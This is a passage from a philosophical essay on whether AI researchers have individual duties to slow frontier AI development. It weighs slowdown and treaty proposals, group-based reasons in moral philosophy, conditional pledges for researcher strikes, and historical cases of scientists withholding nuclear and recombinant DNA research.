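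Lifland welcomes the waiting period but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

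Lifland also co-wrote the non-profit AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes such a slowdown under the name Plan A. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and companies would make their research public so that dozens of others could catch up. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would move almost all AI chips into data centres that both could inspect, and would raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant humans, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

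Alexander also gives three reasons why the plan doesn't go more slowly. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse after some years or decades. Either country might hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to gain a decisive advantage after a decade or more. Chips and algorithms will improve until people can train dangerous AI on hardware that nobody can track.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than several existing models used, and require approval for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. The treaty would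 also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limit on training. The computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so after two years a run at the limit would achieve what takes nine times as much computing today.

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would forgo benefits, impose costs on industry, give up the US lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and note that governments act strictly against far less likely dangers, as in the nuclear industry. Their argument sets a limit on risk, whereas Amodei mostly weighs risks against benefits. They respond to people who would rather pause later by saying that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous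 system, governments would have to control how people use chips as well as how they train new models. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

Researchers cannot sign a treaty or pass a law, so none of the more ambitious proposals is a joint plan for researchers alone. Bacharach's definition asks for the best *feasible* combination of the team's own actions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right plan to people who probably won't listen. A team of researchers has to ask which of its own actions would make a good government plan more likely, and what its members would do if governments adopted one:

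| Plan | A researcher's part |
|---|---|
| Continue with safeguards | Keep working, test models and report the risks |
| Build the means to slow down | Develop ways to check that others have slowed down |
| Slow the frontier by law | Open her work to evaluators, and wait before using a new model to build the next |
| Delay superintelligence to 2040 | Publish her research and stay below the permitted level |
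| Halt by treaty | Stop the prohibited research and let inspectors interview her |

### The case against slowing down

Any delay postpones the benefits of AI. Suppose a year's delay means 20 million people die of diseases that AI would have cured. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would still save more than 20 million lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks the delay would reduce the risk by less than that, or would increase it by giving the lead to careless developers, should oppose it. A limit on imposed risk gives less weight to the 20 million deaths, because the researchers would have failed to save those people but would not have killed them, though that distinction would matter little to the patients.

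Some people think we might lose the benefits permanently. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Progress depends on a huge flow of investment, and if a pause frightened investors away, progress might be very hard to restart. This objection is stronger against a halt of uncertain length than against Plan A, under which the economy would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But that forecast comes from people who favour the plan.

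David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the politics of a slowdown. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits on frontier*, 2026), which is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. In September, he had already told worried companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and said that product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline them (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

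The suspicion is reasonable. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic made an earlier call for a pause days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares. But a plan can enrich the people who propose it and still be good for everyone else, so we have to look at who would bear the burden of each rule. A waiting period mostly restrains the companies with the newest models. Audits and licences cost a small company proportionally more, so they would protect the leaders if the law applied them to everyone. Plan A is unlikely to be a scheme for protecting the leaders, since it would let dozens of companies catch up with them.

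Sacks's alternative leaves each company to slow down alone, which is the problem a joint plan is supposed to solve. Courts can make a company pay for a faulty product, but no more than the company owns, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks liability alone does not give companies the right incentives.

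### When members rank the plans differently

Some researchers rank the plans differently because they disagree about the facts. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks doing so will take many years. Evidence about how fast safety research is advancing could bring them closer together. It would have less effect on someone who agrees with Lifland about the facts but, like wolajacy, fears a world without superintelligence more than a moderate risk of extinction.

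Simple team reasoning, which needs an agreed best plan, gives no answer in either case. The team could vote, but voting can fail too. Suppose three researchers rank three plans as follows:

| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Continue | Slow down | Halt |
| **Ben** | Slow down | Halt | Continue |
| **Chloe** | Halt | Continue | Slow down |

Chloe thinks that a modest slowdown would give up the lead without gaining enough time. Two of the three prefer continuing to slowing down, two prefer slowing down to halting, and two prefer halting to continuing. Whichever plan they adopt, a majority would prefer another. If Chloe preferred slowing down to continuing, slowing down would beat both other plans by two votes to one. More generally, if the plans run from fast to slow and everyone prefers plans closer to her own favourite over those further away, the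 middle member's favourite beats every other plan.

Requiring mutual advantage would give Ana a veto. If the work continues without an agreement, she already has what she wants, and any other plan makes her worse off. Ben and Chloe could still form a smaller team without her. Both prefer a halt to continuing, but they may be too few to bring one about.

Researchers may not have to agree on the whole plan before they start. Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal, and Scher and colleagues would build up to their treaty in stages, starting with transparency. So researchers who favour quite different plans can all help evaluators and develop ways to verify a slowdown. Those who want a halt have reason to insist on a date for the next stage, because they believe chips become harder to track every year.

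A tie is also a real possibility. Lifland would accept either Plan A or the treaty. One of Plan A's authors, replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, wrote that the longer halt "might even be better". To break a tie, the members need a vote, a leader or some feature that makes one plan stand out. Governments could put off the choice for a while, because both plans begin with finding and monitoring the world's AI chips.

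A researcher who discovers a much more efficient algorithm has less time. Under Plan A she should eventually publish it, while under the treaty she should not have been looking for it. The reader objected that open research might produce an algorithm powerful enough to be dangerous on modest hardware. The author replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Until her colleagues settle on a plan, she has good reason to keep the algorithm to herself, because she can still publish it later but cannot undo publication.

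## Whether a duty of the field gives each researcher a duty

Even if researchers agreed that the field ought to hold back from risky capabilities work, it might not follow that each of them ought to hold back. A field can do things that no member can do alone, so it may have duties that no member has.

People often assign responsibility for AI to groups. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different actors are for dealing with each risk. They agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI bear the highest responsibility for most risks, and gave users at most a moderate share. These ratings don't settle what any one employee of a developer should do. An individual developer whom *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) calls Simon described AI systems in 2021 as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with responsibility spread across them.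 Another, Manish, argued in 2023 that developers can't shift responsibility onto the data.

Dietz separates the question of what a group has reason to do from the question of when this gives a member reason to do her part. A collective reason is one the group has, while a group-based reason is an individual's reason to do, or not do, a part in what the group does. Neither kind determines who deserves blame, because someone can have a strong reason to resist a temptation and still have a good excuse for giving in.

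### Reasons that belong to a group

In Gibbard's case, the best outcome is for two people both to do B, and a mismatch is very bad. Suppose they both do A, and each would have done A whatever the other did. Neither made a mistake given the other's choice, but something has gone wrong.

Dietz looks for an explanation of what went wrong that mentions only individuals and doesn't find one. We can't say that each should have done B, since doing B alone would have been a disaster. We can't blame them for failing to suggest B beforehand, because neither would have listened. We could criticise their characters, or call the outcome unfortunate as we would a flood, but this would leave out the wrong choice they made together and could together have avoided. Dietz concludes that the two of them together had a decisive reason to do B, although neither had one separately. Parfit had considered and rejected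 this conclusion.

In Dietz's other main case, a firing squad based on Parfit's two gunmen, you and I shoot an innocent person, and each of us would have fired even if the other had not. Either shot was enough to kill, so neither of us made the victim die sooner. Each of us may still count as a killer, but Dietz thinks this kind of killing is less serious than the ordinary kind. He imagines a doctor with two dying patients and a drug that would cure their disease but painlessly kill them at the moment the disease would have. The drug would also make their organs safe to transplant. The patients refuse it, but the doctor could save someone else's life by giving it to them anyway. It is at least debatable whether she should, while the shooting is clearly wrong. Dietz argues that it is so wrong because you and I together did make the victim die sooner, so we had a strong reason as a pair not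 to shoot.

Dietz argues that being part of something bad isn't enough to make my shot wrong. In his example, a man's body makes so much of a certain chemical that it causes him pain. His favourite food contains the same chemical, but eating it makes him feel no worse. If I offer him some, the chemical in the food joins with the rest to cause his pain, yet I do nothing wrong. My shot is different because it combined with another person's act rather than with a natural process.

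Groups can also have reasons to benefit themselves. If two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma could talk and agreed to harm each other, their agreement would be self-destructive as well as unkind. Dietz infers that a group has a reason to do whatever is better for all its members.

### Passing a group's reason to its members

Dietz tests four principles about when a member should do her part in what the group ought to do. One comes from Woodard's *Group-Based Reasons for Action* (2003) and another from the philosopher Frank Jackson.

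| Principle | If we together ought to do something |
|---|---|
| Simple principle | Each of us ought to do her part |
| Woodard's principle | I may have some reason to do my part even if the others won't do theirs |
| Jackson's principle | I ought to do my part, provided that we will then have done the whole thing |
| Dietz's principle | I have some reason to do my part, on the same condition |

The simple principle fails when others don't cooperate. Suppose we ought to paint a house together and my part is to mix the paints. If you abandon the project and I can't finish it alone, mixing the paints wastes my time. In Gibbard's case, the result is far worse than wasted time if I do B while you do A.

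Woodard's principle is more cautious, since it gives me only *some* reason to do my part. Dietz replies that even a very weak reason can lead to disaster if the stakes are high enough. In his version of Gibbard's case, a million lives are in danger:

| | You do A | You do B |
|---|---|---|
| **I do A** | 100 people live | All die |
| **I do B** | All die | All live |

Suppose the strength of a reason to save lives equals the number of lives that could be saved. We could save 1,000,000 people by both doing B, so together we have a reason of strength 1,000,000 to do B. Suppose also that if you won't cooperate, my reason to do my part is only one thousandth as strong as the group's, which gives it a strength of 1,000. If you do A, I can save 100 people by doing A too, so I have an individual reason of strength 100 to do A. My group-based reason to do B is ten times as strong, so I ought to do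 B, even though that saves nobody and lets 100 people die.

With a smaller fraction, the same problem arises when more lives are at stake. At one part in 100,000, my group-based reason has a strength of 10, so I should save the hundred people. But if a billion lives were in danger, it would have a strength of 10,000. Woodard could cap the strength of such reasons, but Dietz thinks any particular cap would be arbitrary.

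The stakes in AI are high enough for this to matter. If the field could remove a 1% risk of killing eight billion people, its reason to do so would have a strength of 80 million on this scale, and one thousandth of that is 80,000. A researcher would then have to stop work even if being replaced by someone more careless caused 50,000 deaths on average.

Jackson's principle avoids these results because it applies only when the others will do their parts. But suppose you and I are about to rescue two strangers when I learn that my child is in danger elsewhere. Jackson's principle implies that I ought to carry on with the rescue and let my child die. One reply is that the group's duty changes once a member's child is in danger. Dietz (2021), in *Collective Reasons and Agent-Relativity*, answers by changing the case so that the two people we are about to rescue are your children. Even if the group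 takes on both parents' reasons, two children outweigh one, so the group should save yours, although I should still save mine.

Dietz therefore claims only that I have *a* reason to do my part. A researcher who supports a sick parent might have a reason to join a stoppage that is certain to succeed, but a stronger reason to keep her salary. His principle also covers reasons against acting. If we have a reason not to do something, and we will do it if I do my part, then I have a reason not to do my part.

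### Woodard's case for acting alone

Most philosophers who accept group-based reasons think such reasons exist only when enough others are willing to cooperate. Woodard calls this the willingness requirement and rejects it. His main example, from Bernard Williams, closely resembles the worried researcher's problem. George is a newly qualified chemist with a young family, and his only job offer is in chemical weapons research. If he refuses, another chemist will do the work just as well and just as eagerly. Woodard thinks George should refuse, because the best thing chemists could do together is stop this research, and refusing is George's part in that even though the others won't do theirs.

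Woodard thinks a moratorium that will never happen can still give George a reason, and he compares it with a personal plan. Someone deciding whether to diet still counts the diet as an option even if she predicts that she will give it up. She asks what she could do, and Woodard thinks we should ask the same about groups. A critic could answer that the dieter's prediction depends partly on her own decision, whereas George has no influence over the other chemists. Woodard admits this difference but says that in both cases predictions affect only how strong a reason is, not what the options are.

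Woodard weighs group-based reasons against individual ones when playing one's part in the best joint plan would lead to disaster. In another of Williams's cases, Pedro will kill 20 captives unless Jim shoots one of them. The best joint plan is for neither man to shoot anyone, which gives Jim a group-based reason to refuse. But Jim also has an individual reason to save 19 people, and Woodard thinks it is much stronger. In George's case, Woodard thinks the group-based reason is stronger.

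These verdicts are plausible, but to derive them we would need a rule for how strong group-based reasons are, and Woodard doesn't give one. Multiplying the strength of the group's reason by the chance that the others will cooperate gives the right answer in the million-lives case, where that chance is zero. But the chance is also practically zero in George's case, so under this rule he would have almost no reason to refuse.

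In *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, Woodard (2017) looks for cases in which acting alone does neither good nor harm. Whenever Paddy cuts his carbon emissions by 100 grams, a man called Compo emits 100 grams more. Woodard thinks Paddy may still have a reason to cut his emissions. In a more disturbing case, you are about to buy a lampshade when you discover that it is made with human skin. Another buyer is waiting to take it, but surely you still have a reason to refuse.

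Dietz could explain the lampshade differently. Discussing Jim, he says that we always have some reason not to kill, whatever the best joint plan is, but that we don't always have a reason to mix paints. Buying the lampshade may likewise be wrong in itself, and so may designing chemical weapons. Woodard accepts that we can have weak reasons even for pointless acts. If two neighbours could mend his fence but don't intend to, he thinks he has a slight reason to open the door for them and a much better reason not to bother.

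In a footnote to the 2003 paper, Woodard considers the possibility that people have no group-based reason to act when the others are *reasonably* unwilling to do their part. Under this restriction, an AI researcher would have no such reason to join a halt if her colleagues refused to stop because they had studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is small. She would still have one if they refused only because they wanted their shares to rise.

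### When the group's reason adds something

Dietz's own principle can count the same benefit twice. Suppose two people are in danger, and I have time either to help you save one or to save the other by myself. If I help you, I save a life and so do we, so I seem to have two reasons to help you and only one to save the other person. But a life doesn't matter more because two people saved it. Dietz therefore adds that if an individual reason and a group-based reason come from the same feature of the outcome, we can't add their strengths together.

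Surprisingly, this means that a group's general reasons to do good never change what a member ought to do. The earlier example of ten researchers shows why. The group gains 100 if at least seven of them hold back, and loses 5 for each one who does.

| Others who hold back | Effect if I hold back too | What the group's reason adds |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer | −5 | Nothing, because the plan fails anyway |
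| Six | +95 | Nothing, because I already have an individual reason to secure the same gain |
| Seven or more | −5 | Nothing, because the plan succeeds whatever I do |

In the last row, where seven others hold back, I can do my part in a successful plan by holding back too. I can also do my part in another successful plan by carrying on while they hold back. The two plans give me equally strong group-based reasons, so these reasons cancel out. This assumes that the others would agree to either plan. If they wouldn't, the result holds only if people can act as a group without intending to, which Dietz leaves open.

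The argument doesn't apply to every kind of reason. A reason to save a life concerns a result, which a person and a group can both bring about at once, but a reason not to kill concerns the act and whoever performs it. In the firing squad case, our joint act is a killing that brings the victim's death forward, but my shot alone is not. The pair's reason therefore differs from any I already had, and it can give me an additional reason not to shoot.

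The same is true of a group's reason to benefit its own members. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who gives her own payoff more than 80% of the weight prefers to carry on even if the other researcher holds back as agreed. If she is only slightly above that threshold, the fact that holding back is better for both of them can, on Dietz's view, give her enough extra reason to hold back.

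### A wrong that will go on without her

Dietz's principle treats a researcher's reasons to join a good plan differently from her reasons to stay out of a bad one. If the field ought to hold back, she has a group-based reason to do so only if the field will hold back once she joins in, so she has none while her colleagues carry on. But suppose the field is wrongly exposing people to danger. Because her colleagues are carrying on, the field will do this if she does her part, so she has a reason not to do her part. "It will go on without me" is therefore a good answer to someone who asks her to join a halt that isn't happening, but not to someone who asks her to stay out of a wrong.

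Whether the field's duty gives each researcher a duty depends on why the field's work is wrong. If the only objection is that AI will probably kill more people than it saves, the field has only a general reason to do good, which adds nothing to the reasons each researcher already has. For the field's duty to give her a new one, the objection has to be that imposing such a risk on people who never agreed to it wrongs them, as killing them would. A researcher can make this objection if she thinks there is a limit to the risk anyone may impose on others, but not if she only weighs benefits against risks. Dietz argues for the case of killing. Extending his argument to risk is a further step, though a natural one, since a firing squad whose guns had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of going off would still wrong the person in front of it.

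Jedenheim Edling (2019), in *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons*, uses a variant of the firing squad case to show a flaw in Dietz's principle. You are going to shoot, and I am deciding whether to. If I refrain, you shoot and I don't, and the victim dies. The two of us have a reason against that combination of acts, since it would be better if neither of us shot. By Dietz's principle, I therefore have a reason against *refraining*, which is absurd. I have an equally strong reason against shooting, so the two cancel out, but Jedenheim Edling thinks I should not have any reason against refraining to begin with.

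His objection concerns reasons to make outcomes better, and Dietz has a better reply when the reason is not to kill. If only you shoot, you have killed someone, but it is hard to see how the two of us have killed anyone together. So I have a reason against shooting and none against refraining. This reply works only for groups that a person can leave by refusing to do the work. A researcher who resigns is no longer one of the people building dangerous AI. But if we say that humanity is endangering itself, she still belongs to the group that is doing so.

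The field's work may not be a single act that a researcher could take part in. A lab's training run clearly is one, because managers plan it and employees carry out their parts. The race between labs is more like two people overfishing the same waters when neither intends that they deplete the stock. Dietz says members of a firing squad kill their victim together whether or not they intend to act as a group. But he leaves open whether a member has a group-based reason when the others merely happen to do their parts.

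Woodard describes three views, on which a group-based reason might require that the group act as an agent, that the others will do their parts for whatever motive, or only that they *could* do them. Against the first view, he imagines Paddy playing Hi-Lo with a bungling saboteur who tries to ruin the result but always makes the cooperative choice. Paddy has as much reason to choose high as he would with a loyal partner. By the same argument, a researcher would have as much reason to complete the slowdown if a rival lab stopped only because its chips didn't arrive as if it stopped out of concern.

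Even if a group must intend what it does, the researcher can still have a reason not to take part in her own lab's work, and that is enough for most practical purposes. The question of intention matters more for a university researcher who publishes a method that several labs then use. She never joined the labs' plans, so she has a group-based reason not to publish only if people can wrong others together without intending to act together.

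If membership doesn't require intention, it is harder to say who is in the group. *Participation and Collective Harm* takes up Parfit's question of whom to count when we appeal to what groups do. Woodard would leave out people whose acts contribute nothing. If two people mend a fence, we gain nothing by describing them as a group of three that includes Donald Trump. This test excludes an astronomer who uses AI to classify galaxies. It would also exclude any capabilities researcher whom her lab could easily replace, if "contributes nothing" meant that the risk would be the same without her. We should ask instead whether her work is among the actual causes. Katz doubts that a shopper joins in a group's act, but takes this approach in arguing that a purchase can contribute to a harm that would have happened anyway.

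By this standard, a replaceable researcher is at least as involved as a member of the firing squad. Both bullets hit the victim, so each shooter can point to the other's bullet. But while the researcher stays, her potential replacement does nothing, and the work that causes the danger is hers. People can also be involved to different extents. *Participation and Degrees* argues that reasons against taking part come in degrees, so the person who designs a training run might have a stronger reason than the person who looks after the building.

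Dietz doesn't say how strong these reasons are, though their strength could determine what a researcher should do. Suppose a thousand people shoot one victim. If each has the group's full reason not to kill, no salary could justify joining in. If the reason is divided among them, each has a thousandth of it, and a modest salary might justify joining. Dividing it seems wrong, since a murderer could then weaken his own reason not to kill by recruiting more people. But giving each person the full reason brings back the problem with high stakes, because a researcher would have to leave her lab even if someone reckless would take her place and kill thousands.

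A researcher whose replacement would be just as careful is in George's position, since she keeps a job by staying and would make nobody less safe by leaving. A researcher who stays because her replacement would be reckless is in Jim's position, since she takes part in a wrong to make it smaller. Even if both have a reason not to take part, that reason is much more likely to be decisive for the first researcher. Many people at AI companies describe their position as Jim's. To support this claim, a researcher needs evidence that her replacement would be more reckless than she is, and a belief that rival companies are reckless is not evidence of that.

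### Duties that depend on thinking as "we"

Schwenkenbecher thinks people have a duty together when each of them should reason as "we", rather than when a group has a duty that passes down to them. *Collective Moral Obligations* gives sufficient conditions for such a duty. Each person, if conscientious, must have reason to believe that a joint option is morally best, to include it among her options, and to work out her own part from it. They must also be able to carry out the option together, without an undue burden or a more important duty elsewhere.

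People can meet these conditions without knowing what the others will do. Suppose two people are in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each has a red button, and a man trapped under a log will go free only if both press. Schwenkenbecher thinks each should press.

Pressing a button requires no sacrifice, whereas holding back could end a researcher's career. That may be an undue burden, at least while the chance of success is small. Researchers also disagree about whether a halt is best, and Schwenkenbecher holds that duties depend on what a conscientious person would conclude from the evidence. A researcher who has looked carefully and sees little danger may therefore have no duty to stop, though one who has avoided looking may have that duty without knowing it. Researchers more clearly have the modest duties she derives from the same account, which are to find out whether others are willing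 to stop and to say so if they are willing themselves.

In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson think she ties the group's duty too closely to its members' duties. In their main example, Agnetha and Benny reach a burning building from opposite sides and can't talk to each other. They can save one child if both go to the first room, two if both go to the second, and none if they go to different rooms. Blomberg and Petersson say the two of them must save the two children.

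Now suppose each knows the other is too weak-willed to go through with it. It would be pointless for either to think as "we" or to run to the second room, so neither has a duty to. According to Blomberg and Petersson, Schwenkenbecher would have to conclude that they have no duty together either. Yet if the children die, it seems right to blame the pair. So Blomberg and Petersson require only that people be *able* to see the situation as the group's, reason about it, and carry out the best option together. Schwenkenbecher may have an answer. In her 2019 paper, she allows that people may have a duty to help even when they know too few others will, though other considerations can outweigh that duty.

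Other philosophers object that if Benny won't help, Agnetha and Benny aren't able to save the children. Blomberg and Petersson borrow a reply from the philosopher Barbara Vetter. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, together they can play a duet, even if both refuse to. Their refusal takes away the opportunity to play it, but they still have the ability. On this view, AI researchers can't escape a collective duty just by being unwilling to stop.

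In a variant with five children, Agnetha and Benny can each save one child alone, or save three together. If morality lets a person give extra weight to what she does herself, Agnetha is permitted to save one child for certain when she reasons as an individual, but is required to try for the three when she reasons as part of the pair. Blomberg and Petersson think no neutral standpoint settles which answer is final. A safety researcher faces something similar if she can reduce the danger a little by continuing her work, or a great deal by joining a stoppage that might fail.

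Blomberg and Petersson are wary of applying such examples to large groups. Agnetha and Benny can see each other, know what is at stake and face only one emergency. People picked at random from the world's population do not have a collective duty merely because each of them can think in terms of "we". The staff of one lab, who can meet and talk, are therefore more likely to have a collective duty than everyone who publishes on machine learning.

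### If no member should have acted differently

Dietz accepts that a group can do wrong when no member should have done anything else, and so do Blomberg and Petersson. Nefsky (2012), in *The Morality of Collective Harm*, doubts that this means much. If we say that a group acted wrongly, but not that any member had even a reason to act differently, then in Nefsky's words, which Dietz quotes, "it doesn't seem to be a normative claim at all".

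Dietz replies that what groups ought to do matters in its own right. He adds that the two people in Gibbard's case can avoid the outcome where both do A by aiming at what is best for them to do together. This is a good reply, but it partly supports Nefsky, because it shows that a claim about what a group ought to do matters because it can change what people do. If no researcher could be persuaded to change course, and everyone knew it, "the field ought to stop" would give nobody anything to do. Real researchers can be persuaded, so one who believes the field ought to stop has a reason to propose a halt and ask who would join it.

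In a later paper, *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that we first need to explain how a person's act could help to bring about the result, and that other moral considerations can then build on that. This challenges any researcher who resigns only to avoid taking part. If she leaves quietly and an equally able person takes over the next week, she no longer takes part in a wrong, but the people in danger are no safer. Jacob Coxon's public resignation may not have slowed Anthropic's work, but it gave other researchers who were thinking of stopping some evidence that they would not be the only ones.

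## Pledges and moratoria as sources of assurance

Jacob Coxon resigned without knowing whether anyone would follow him. A conditional pledge lets people find out whether others will join them before they act. Each person promises to act only if enough others make the same promise. Crowdfunding sites work this way when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. If the signers keep their word, a pledge gives them the assurance that Sugden's version of team reasoning requires.

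An ordinary open letter doesn't assure each lab that the others will act. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

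### How a conditional pledge works

In the earlier example, ten researchers together gain 100 if at least seven of them hold back. Suppose they share the gain equally, so each gets 10 if the plan succeeds. Anyone who holds back loses 5. Their pledge takes effect once seven have signed.

| Others who sign | What I get if I sign | What I get if I don't |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Six | 5 | 0 |
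| Seven or more | 5 | 10 |

If everyone keeps the pledge, a signer can't end up worse off than she is now, because she holds back only when the plan succeeds. This removes her fear of holding back in vain. She may still be tempted to leave it to the others, because if seven of them sign anyway, she does better by staying out. Requiring all ten signatures would remove that temptation, since the plan would then fail without her, but it would also let any one person block the plan.

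When five or fewer others sign, she gets nothing whether or not she signs, so she may not bother. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed in 1998 that the organiser of such a scheme pay everyone who signed if it misses its threshold. Signing would then be better in that case too. The payment would attract some people who expect the pledge to fail, but the pledge would bind them if they were wrong.

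People may also break their promises once the pledge takes effect. The Free State Project, an American libertarian movement, asked people to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that target in 2016, but by 2022 only about 6,000 had moved. Holding back from work is easier to check than a plan to move some day, at least for colleagues in the same building, but it could require just as great a sacrifice from a signer.

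### The proposal for AI researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests a pledge for employees of seven companies, including two Chinese ones. If at least N employees of each company signed, all the signers would stop capabilities work for at least K months. They could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves N and K open, and would begin with a survey to find out which version researchers might accept.

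Signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The organisers would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, but would publish how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. The public could then see how many researchers were ready to make a sacrifice, and signers could prepare as the numbers approached the threshold.

If a pledge requires N people from every company, the staff of any one company can block it. The July 2026 statement didn't ask its signers to give up anything, yet on the first day only 18 of them worked for companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A pledge with the same signers would have failed if N had been 19. If N were 10, 70 people could trigger the pledge, but their absence would hardly slow companies that employ thousands. If each of the seven companies had an independent 80% chance of reaching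 its threshold, there would be only a 21% chance that all seven would reach it. Leaving out the Chinese companies would raise that to 33%. A better rule might combine a small minimum at each company with a much larger total.

The published numbers could also be misleading. While the threshold is far away, people can sign without expecting to do anything. The proposal would let them withdraw if their circumstances changed, so those who signed for show could drop out as the threshold came closer. The organisers could reduce this problem by barring withdrawals from some weeks before the pledge took effect, except for people who had left their company.

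The proposal acknowledges several practical difficulties, including the lack of a known risk-free way to verify a work email address without alerting the employer. Signers could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford several months without pay. About two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, and those on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. A hardship fund could cover their lost pay, but it couldn't replace a visa. Researchers in China might face closer government scrutiny and penalties worse than dismissal. Even the survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, because it would ask identifiable people about plans that could get them fired.

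One reader of the proposal estimated that the companies he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. A shorter stoppage would depend less on them. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, Abu Baker (2026) suggests a strike of two weeks to a month and argues that the United States could do this without losing its lead over China. In a reply to a related post, another user noted that a Chinese model released in October 2026 had reached a level that an American model first passed in April. If the gap is about six months, one month without capabilities work would not close it.

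The strikers would demand progress towards an international framework for a pause and spend their time lobbying for it. Abu Baker would like safety researchers to join because he believes companies need alignment work to advance. That is a gamble, since a company might carry on without it. He also expects that acting together, at a time when chief executives accept the need to slow down, would lower the risk to each employee. Acting together does give some protection, but executives who favour a slower pace may still dismiss people who stop work. US labour law protects employees who strike over pay or working conditions, but it is much less clear that it protects those who strike because they think their product endangers the public.

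### Three attempts by scientists to hold back

In February 1939, soon after news of nuclear fission reached America, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris. If a uranium nucleus released neutrons when it split, those neutrons might split other nuclei in a chain reaction, and someone might build a bomb. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, wanted physicists outside Germany to stop publishing results on neutron release.

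The Americans made something close to a conditional pledge. Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's groups sent papers to the *Physical Review*, which recorded the date, but asked the editor not to print them while they waited for answers from abroad. British physicists were willing to cooperate. Joliot's group had already reported in *Nature* in March that fission releases neutrons. When a telegram from America asked the group to hold back further results, Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press already knew about related work. Szilard had also promised in February to cable if the Americans agreed to keep quiet, and no cable had come. The Americans then published their papers. On 22 April the Paris group reported in *Nature* that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which made a chain reaction look likely. Two days later, the Hamburg chemists Paul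 Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German War Office that recent nuclear physics would probably make a vastly more powerful explosive possible.

Szilard's plan for secrecy needed everyone to take part, since a single published paper was enough to inform the Germans. Joliot had no promise from the others and some evidence that their results were leaking. He also strongly wanted to be first. By Sugden's standard he lacked assurance, even if he shared Szilard's fears.

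Secrecy worked in 1940. War had broken out, and Joliot's group had itself left a paper on chain reactions in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences. In the United States, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which advised them on what to hold back. Editors and authors complied voluntarily. Physicists who held back a paper could expect the journals to treat their rivals' papers the same way, and they kept their claim to priority because the journal recorded when each paper arrived. Louis Turner's paper on how uranium might yield a new nuclear fuel was not published until 1946. Official secrecy replaced the voluntary system as the government took over the work.

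These physicists withheld their results but continued their research, and within five years the United States had built the bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a weapon. An agreement among AI researchers to stop publishing would likewise keep dangerous methods from some people, but the companies that already had those methods would continue their work.

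By 1974, biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and some feared creating a new disease. In July of that year, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* that asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

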